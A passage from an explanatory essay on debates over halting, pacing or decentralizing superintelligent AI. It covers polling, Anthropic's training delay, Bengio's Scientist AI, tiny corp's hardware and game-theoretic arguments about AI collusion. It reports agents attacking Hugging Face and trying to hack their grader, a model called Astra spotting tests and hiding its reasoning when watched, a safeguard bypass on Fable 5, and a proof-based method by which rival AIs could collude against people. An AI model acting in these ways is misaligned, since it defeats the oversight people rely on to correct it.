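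A ban also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness might accept the risk, and a ban would take away a chance of a cure. The consent argument therefore concerns who should decide and doesn't settle whether to build. If large majorities everywhere voted to go ahead despite a 20% risk, anyone who objected only to the lack of consent would have no reason left to stop the companies.

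The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which its preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

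The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. The signers include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Support crosses party lines, but only people who agree with a petition sign it. The petition also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

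### What the public wants

Polls measure public support better than petitions do, although the answers depend heavily on the question. When the choice is between stopping and carrying on, people tend to prefer stopping. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll from late September 2026 in which 58% of 1,000 registered US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, defined it as AI that would outdo people at almost everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. That month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

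Public First polled more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. It asked them to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for large benefits. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Among Americans, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. People who voted for Trump in 2024 split more evenly, 44% to 40%.

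Support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose regulation instead. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems until research proved such systems safe. Another was a set of safety standards that would require developers to guard against extreme risks.

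| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or a temporary ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| No regulation or safety standards | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| A temporary ban or safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Most voters would rather get that proof through standards than through a ban. However, the poll's wording favoured standards by describing them as preventing AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

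Other polls also suggest that Americans want AI to slow down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in September thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults that month, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several countries in the Politico poll, including some in Europe, a majority would accept falling behind other countries if it made AI safer.

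People can want the benefits of superhuman AI and still reject the risk. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. Of those surveyed, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it as they would any other product, or faster. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, another 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The pollster had told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, which may have made their answers more cautious.

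Few voters treat AI as an urgent issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 49.5% of Americans surveyed rejected the view that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% said that not creating it would be irresponsible.

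Most of these polls come from North America and Western Europe. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,800 adults polled in Russia in November said fears of AI escaping human control were justified, but the pollsters did not ask about a halt. The polls also leave out China and India, where about a third of the world's people live, so they can't show whether humanity as a whole consents.

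### People who have not been born

For some philosophers, the main reason to wait is future generations, whom no poll can include. Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would end humanity's chance to spread to other galaxies and support vastly more people. On his conservative estimate, each second of delay in spreading loses the chance of about 10¹⁴ lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would.

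Suppose the future could last T years and every year is worth the same. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of the total. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by Δ, it raises the expected value of the future by at least a share Δ. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when

d < Δ × T

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, humanity should be willing to wait 10 million years.

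This reasoning assumes that it is good to bring more happy people into existence, so their never being born is a loss even though nobody suffers it. Someone who holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody will disagree. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to hurry, and his 2026 paper works out that view in detail. For people now alive, another year of waiting is worth it only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by at least roughly 0.8%, the share of them who die in a year. If future people count equally, a rise of one part in a billion is enough.

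On one intermediate view, merely possible people may have no claim to be born, but extinction would still be much worse than eight billion separate deaths because it would end families, languages and projects that living people hope will outlast them.

The figure of 10 million years also holds only if nothing else destroys humanity first. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and a superintelligence would remove them, lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point would justify a wait of only about ten years. Large improvements in safety would still justify a long wait, about 170 years if they cut that risk from 20% to 5%.

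### The price of waiting

At current rates, about 620 million people, or 7.5% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year halt. Suppose a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them and given everyone it saved an equally long life. A halt would have to lower the risk from 20% to below 13.5%, or from 50% to below 46%, to save more people than died during it. If the risk were already below 7.5%, even perfect safety would not make up for those deaths. The assumption that everyone would be saved favours haste, because new treatments would take time to reach people and would not save everyone.

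A halt would also postpone new medicines, wealth and scientific discoveries. How much people gave up would depend on what the halt covered. The *Statement on Superintelligence* targets only superintelligence, and its preamble expresses hope that other AI tools will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". The temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll would stop every model more powerful than today's, including any that could help design drugs without endangering anyone.

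It may also be impossible to show in advance that a superintelligence is safe, and Aguirre thinks this is true of any built with methods like today's. He argues that people would have to be superintelligent themselves to predict what it would do. Waiting until such a system is shown to be safe could therefore mean never building it. Aguirre has some hope for AI built in a completely different way, with safety properties that developers can prove mathematically.

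Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a halt faces a related difficulty. Researchers could test weaker systems for decades without learning whether the next step was safe, if such tests reveal little about a superintelligence. But if the tests reveal a lot, developers could proceed in small steps and stop at the first bad sign, as incrementalists hope to do. A halt makes most sense if researchers can learn how AI systems work inside, or find a better way to build them, without first building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they predict disaster only if developers build a superintelligence with current techniques and understanding.

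Even then, researchers could probably offer evidence of safety but no guarantee, and someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

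## The positions in between: build more slowly, build narrower systems, or drop the question

Someone can reject both a quick launch and a ban. The heads of the leading AI companies say they want to keep building superhuman AI, but more slowly. Some scientists want powerful systems that lack the combination of abilities they consider most dangerous. Some critics doubt that superintelligence is coming and think that arguing about it distracts people from the power AI companies already have.

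### Building more slowly

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of this "pacing" and gives two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

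Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both, and he believes another year or two before they become critically capable would let alignment research greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" relies on the same idea, that time is most useful once researchers have advanced systems to study. Amodei, however, also wants to slow development before models become critically capable.

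Under one version of Amodei's plan, the developer of a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* He also wants independent evaluators working inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with China.

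In November, Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It had planned to start that month and will now start in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up restricted clusters to make its weights harder to steal.

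Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and still selling its existing products, but it has put off the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

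The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that the training run waits. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The gain is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. Amodei also expects that research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

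Waiting periods cause longer delays in the group's model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

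Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as the competition allows. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the group's plan for a joint pause to a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up the American lead over China, which he puts at six to 12 months. He too would therefore need an agreement with China or some way to slow it down, and he favours keeping limits on chip exports.

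In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nonetheless calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. If he would not, then China isn't his real reason for continuing.

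People who want a full stop consider pacing hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first said that Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that nobody will be able to stop AI after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then gain only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

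Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only the company knew the original start date and only it will know when training begins. The blog still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its October share prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could settle such doubts. Anthropic has promised six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff, but Mother Jones notes that this access depends on company policy, and Mowshowitz reports that the companies are already withholding some things to protect their secrets.

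OpenAI also slowed down briefly when it found how good Astra was at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The testers found that, about half the time, Astra could tell they were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Amodei's checkpoints would have the same weakness, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested.

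Competition makes a longer voluntary delay unlikely. OpenAI's rules let it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research if necessary. Their letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, all supported Amodei's September plan, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

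### Building tools instead of agents

Aguirre would change the kind of system companies build, whereas pacing changes only how fast they approach superintelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable, but it does one job when someone asks. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A system with all three properties could do a person's whole job without supervision and could pursue an aim by means that nobody had considered. Aguirre would forbid such systems and allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the properties.

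All three properties are matters of degree, and the best products of 2026, such as Fable 5.2, already have a good deal of each. When Aguirre wrote his essay, his rule would mostly have stopped companies from building something new. Now a government might have to make them remove features that customers pay for, depending on where it drew the line. Aguirre also proposes a limit that is easier to measure, a cap of 10²⁷ calculations on training any one model. That is about eight times the total for the trillion-weight model described earlier. But the cap is only a rough substitute for a rule about autonomy, because better methods produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations.

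Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, would remove the goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and does not act in it. One part of the system would produce theories that could account for the data. The other would answer questions by consulting all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that the data support better:

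P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system adds up the risk estimates from all the theories, weighting each by the probability that the theory is right. Suppose someone asks whether releasing a modified bacterium would cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 90% chance of being right, the risk of harm is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 10% chance of being right, the risk is 20%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the safety limit is 1%, the release should not go ahead, although a system that used only the more likely theory would have approved it.

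Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail on AI agents, blocking any action whose estimated risk is too high. Training would reward the system for accurate probabilities rather than for achieving results in the world, so it should have nothing to gain by deceiving people. But nobody can list every theory and add up the results, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. The approximation might be worst for unfamiliar dangers, where accuracy matters most. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

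Even a perfect question-answerer can become part of an agent. In 2023, hobbyists turned GPT-4 into an agent with a short program called Auto-GPT, which prompted the model for the next step towards a goal, carried out that step, fed the result back to the model and repeated the process. The agent was unreliable, partly because small errors add up over a long task. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a 50-step task succeeds about 8% of the time. If each step has a 99.9% chance, the task succeeds about 95% of the time. A more accurate tool therefore makes a better agent when used in a program like this.

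Whether the tool remains a tool then depends largely on who controls the hardware. A company that rents out a model can look for the long chains of requests that such programs send and cut the customer off. It can also run a guardrail that the customer cannot access. Someone who has the weights and a machine to run them can write the loop in an afternoon, delete the guardrail and train the model further to act on its own. Many would have an ordinary reason to do so, since software that finishes a job saves more labour than software that only gives advice.

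Wrapping a tool in this way brings back only some of the dangers. A model without aims of its own would give the program honest advice, and the program would pursue whatever aim the user typed in. Hidden goals would be less of a worry, although a program that follows a plan exactly can still do damage its user didn't foresee. Misuse would remain, because a malicious owner could use an accurate Scientist AI to find the steps most likely to work. Bengio's design therefore addresses the fear of AI turning on people better than the fear of misuse, especially if everyone owns a copy.

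### Dropping the question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think both sides exaggerate how suddenly AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly, because habits, laws and training have to change, and because people rightly hesitate to trust unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

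Later in 2025, they explained that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they joined Lifland and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon in publishing a list of views both groups shared. Both agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet and that nobody has solved alignment. They also agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They still disagree, largely about whether that is likely.

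The mixed results from ordinary work so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's picture fairly well, although OpenAI's agents are improving quickly. But slow adoption offers little protection inside the AI companies, where staff use new models as soon as they exist, without waiting for a hospital, court or regulator to change. If AI can speed up its own development, it will do so in the industry where the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest.

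Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence have held up less well. They argued that AI could far outperform people at only a few intellectual tasks, because people also use tools and work in teams. But in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that generations of mathematicians had failed to answer. Their more specific predictions are that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Success in mathematics doesn't test either prediction, because a proof is either right or wrong, while elections involve a lot of chance.

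An essay in the magazine Persuasion, often called "Misguided Panic", attacks the idea of superintelligence more directly. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so it makes no sense to speak of machines exceeding human intelligence. Even if that is right, people can still compare how well humans and machines perform specific tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. The essay also argues that a self-improving system must eventually stop improving. It probably must, but its limit could be far above human ability, as it is in chess. METR's estimate that AI has already helped to double the rate of progress at Anthropic is evidence against an early limit, though Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much".

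Two other claims in the essay look weaker after this year. The essay calls modern AI more transparent than older software because users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works, but Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when it had information that someone was reading it. The essay also denies that AI systems will develop goals independent of human direction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not trying to exterminate anyone, but they pursued an aim nobody had given them.

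The essay's more practical point is that the same AI that could help someone design a virus could help others design a vaccine. This is a good reason to regulate the uses of AI. It is less relevant to a ban on superintelligence alone, because that ban would leave today's systems available for medical research.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a technology that might solve everything can be used to justify almost any expense or harm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute says the promise of AGI also keeps money going to the few companies that already control the data and the chips, and that warnings of extinction help these companies by making their products seem all-powerful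 and encouraging a race with China.

Some of the institute's technical arguments now look weak. It relies on scholars who say AI can only compress and remix what people have already made, which is hard to reconcile with AI finding proofs that no person had found. It also cites a survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Their view may still prove right, because companies have changed their methods since then and people still disagree about what counts as AGI.

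The institute's argument about power doesn't depend on these predictions. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a report that it will spend the money on more computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. The company will own those chips whether or not it succeeds. Warnings about AI haven't obviously harmed it either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Common Dreams points out that governments and companies can already use AI for mass surveillance and to monitor workers, without superintelligence.

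It is less clear whether fear of superintelligence distracts people from such problems. Senator Bernie Sanders attacks the greed of technology "oligarchs" and calls for a ban on superintelligence in the same statement. His proposed law would also create a government department to oversee AI, so his worry about extinction has added to his demands on the companies. The institute is more persuasive when it objects to the idea that AGI is inevitable, an idea that gives governments an excuse to do nothing. People who want a ban make the same objection.

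Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on hardware and weights also holds when some of their predictions fail. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because many people would depend on those few, and one mistake or theft could do enormous harm. They would rather prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents from many sources. That approach could work against hackers and fraudsters even if AI became much better than people at mathematics, but it would be far less adequate against a system that could overpower every defender at once.

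## The case for putting the hardware in many hands

Some people argue, more boldly than Narayanan and Kapoor, that powerful AI should be spread widely so that its holders can keep one another in check. They reason that someone will build it whatever governments decide, and that anyone who alone controls it will be able to dominate everyone else. Good intentions are a poor safeguard, because leaders change and power tempts them. The law isn't much better, because a holder strong enough to dominate a country can ignore its courts. They conclude that the safest arrangement is for many people to hold systems of similar strength, so that they can resist one another.

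People who want a halt deny that someone will build such AI regardless, but the rest of the argument still matters if a halt fails. A dispute earlier in 2026 supports the point that goodwill may not be reliable. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic's refusal did restrain the government, but the government could punish the company for it, and another supplier might have agreed to those uses.

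Distributing the hardware widely makes people safer only if no owner is strong enough to defeat the rest, defending oneself with AI isn't much harder than attacking, and the AI systems don't join forces against their owners. George Hotz, the best-known advocate of distributing the hardware, debated the last condition with Yudkowsky in 2023.

### Hotz and the petaflop

Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. His current company, tiny corp, aims to "commoditize the petaflop". A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and commoditizing it means making one seller's version as good as another's, so that buyers can choose on price.

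In *the tiny corp*, an early pitch, Hotz compared an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, with ten gaming graphics cards from Nvidia's rival AMD. The A100 did 312 trillion calculations a second and cost at least $10,450. The ten cards together did 1,230 trillion and cost $9,990, or about a quarter as much per calculation. People bought Nvidia's chips anyway because the software for them was much better. To support PyTorch, the most popular AI software framework, a chip maker had to implement at least 250 basic operations. Hotz's framework, tinygrad, needed 12, which made it easier to run AI on any company's chips. He admitted that tinygrad would take a while to match the speed of PyTorch on Nvidia's hardware.

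The company sells a computer called the tinybox. AI Insider's *The $12,000 AI Independence Box* describes two versions from earlier in 2026. The red one cost $12,000 and had four AMD cards with 64 gigabytes of memory between them. The green one cost $65,000 and had Nvidia cards with 384 gigabytes. It ran at about three petaflops, four times as fast as the red one. According to tiny corp's *the new tinybox*, the company now builds each machine to order, with up to four graphics cards. The new machine weighs 42 pounds, plugs into an ordinary socket and makes less than 50 decibels of noise.

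The red tinybox can run models with 120 billion weights. Such a model takes up 60 gigabytes if the owner compresses each weight to half a byte, which reduces accuracy somewhat. With the same compression, the trillion-weight model described earlier would take up 500 gigabytes, so it would need two green machines, which together cost $130,000.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. The company is accepting orders for the Exabox, a $10 million computer in a 20-foot shipping container, and plans to deliver the first ones in mid-2027. The developer news site daily.dev reports that an Exabox could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations in ten weeks. Training the trillion-weight model takes 40 times as many calculations, so one Exabox would need nearly eight years. Almost everyone who buys a tinybox will therefore depend on somebody else to train a good model and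 publish its weights.

Hotz makes money if people accept his argument, and in his pitch he gives a motive other than safety. He calls himself an accelerationist and wants cheap computing to make "the future" come faster. He made his safety argument in a debate with Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. Hotz doubted that anyone could align AI with humanity as a whole and expected AIs to seek power whatever people did. He thought the best protection was to distribute them so widely that none could dominate. Leahy replied that unless someone solved alignment, AIs could ignore or harm people no matter how many people owned them. He wanted safeguards first and some limits on dangerous knowledge, while Hotz thought openness was a necessary check on governments.

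### What a renter can lose

Buyers of a tinybox don't need an account, and the company doesn't track what they do with it. "This petaflop is your petaflop," tiny corp tells them in its documentation. When people rent AI instead, the provider can cut off their access, monitor their use or change the model, and a government can order it to, all of which happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

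Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company three days later to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

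According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls this way. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the government had blocked one model while several others could write the same code.

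On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

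When the product came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends them to an older model. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that matter for national security, so that officials can test them first. It had already required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which helps it find and study attempts to get round the safeguards. OpenAI came under pressure too. The German broadcaster DW reports that it was asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

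Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted AI to be decentralised, saw the order as a vivid illustration of his views. In *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, he argues that technology and geopolitics make it unrealistic to lock down a central model. The security expert Bruce Schneier also thought the order would not help, but in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he blames the general rise in AI capabilities and thinks any real solution requires collective action that isn't currently possible.

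The episode is weaker support for owning a machine than it first seems. Someone with a tinybox could not have run Fable 5 in June either, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. That person would have kept using an open-weight model, much as Anthropic's customers kept using its older models. Ownership protects people's access to the AI they already have, but the companies that train the newest models still decide who gets them.

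The government was able to stop people from using Fable 5 only because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. That ability would have been very useful if the Amazon researchers had found something as dangerous as officials feared. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, no order to Anthropic could have recovered them.

### Could rival AIs make a deal?

Millions of privately owned machines would not protect people if the AIs running on them united against their owners. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to do this. In the debate, he compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and much stronger AIs to suns, and argued that no number of planets and moons could outweigh a sun. Hotz asked why AIs would unite against people when people fight wars against one another.

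They came to disagree about the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two AIs with different owners could overpower people together and share the gains, but each would gain more by betraying the other. Their payoffs might be:

| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A betrays** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

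A does better by betraying B whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B betrays. The same is true for B, so both betray and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. In the one-shot version they meet only once, so neither can punish the other later. Taking over the world could be like the one-shot version, because the winner might leave nobody able to retaliate.

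During the debate, Hotz called this the crux. He is 99% sure that two complex systems acting in the real world, with limited time, cannot solve the one-shot dilemma. He expects AIs to keep betraying one another indefinitely, which would prevent them from uniting against people. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems would have every reason to find a solution and be clever enough to do so.

Researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, described one solution in 2014. It works for simple programs that can read each other's source code. Each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it betrays. A cheat can't exploit such a program, because there is no valid proof that a cheat will cooperate. When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to commit itself first, but a theorem in logic gets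 them out of the deadlock. Let A mean that the first program cooperates and B that the second does, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Their rules are then

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A

If there were a proof of "A and B", there would also be a proof of each part, and both programs would cooperate. So

□(A and B) → (A and B)

According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it has a proof. "A and B" is a statement of this kind, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that the method can also work when the programs have limited time to search for proofs.

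In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz accepts the result for these special programs but not for programs in general. He expects advanced AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" that nobody can prove much about. He adds that source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that superintelligent systems will be built like today's models, and thinks they may be able to rewrite themselves.

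AIs might not have to reveal their code, however. Each could write a short negotiating program and send it to a neutral computer, where the two programs could read each other and announce a deal. Each AI would still need to know that the computer had run the right programs and that the other AI would keep its word. AI has become much better at writing proofs since 2023, but proving something about a short program is far easier than proving that a huge neural network will keep a promise.

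Hotz's point about secrecy is also weakest for the AIs he wants people to own. A tinybox runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can inspect. Millions of households might run copies of the same few models. Two copies that face the same choice will probably make the same decision, so a copy that cooperates has some reason to expect the other to cooperate too. Owners can make their copies less alike by giving them private instructions or training them further. Even so, a balance would be more secure if people ran models from many makers.

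AIs that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without reading one another's code. Suppose two AIs have a probability p of meeting again after each meeting, and each responds to a betrayal by never cooperating again. With the payoffs above, cooperating brings an expected total of 3/(1 − p), while betraying at the first meeting brings 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when p is 50% or more. Repeated dealings would not prevent a final betrayal during a takeover, but they could let AIs cover up one another's faults for years before that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together without proving anything about one another, but they came from one company, so they are poor evidence of what AIs from rival makers would do.

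Even if Hotz is right about the dilemma, constant fighting among superintelligent systems could badly hurt people. He said in the debate that he would fight back with other people and his own AI, and that a hostile AI would look for easier resources first, such as those on Jupiter. When the moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why it would not come for people afterwards, Hotz replied that this would happen slowly and be a problem for future generations. His confidence also depends on his forecast that AI will advance slowly and predictably. He considers even an economy that doubles every two years "human approachable". If one AI could get far ahead of the others within weeks, a balance of power would not have time to form.

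The dispute matters most if alignment fails. If AIs reliably did what their owners wanted, the danger would come from the owners, since the AIs would join forces only when their owners wanted them to. The AIs' ability to make binding deals could also help people settle conflicts peacefully.

### Spreading power with some limits

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears a single powerful holder of AI as much as Hotz does but has less faith in a balance of power among many holders. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he described online polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years. Most respondents chose the delay, whichever group he named.

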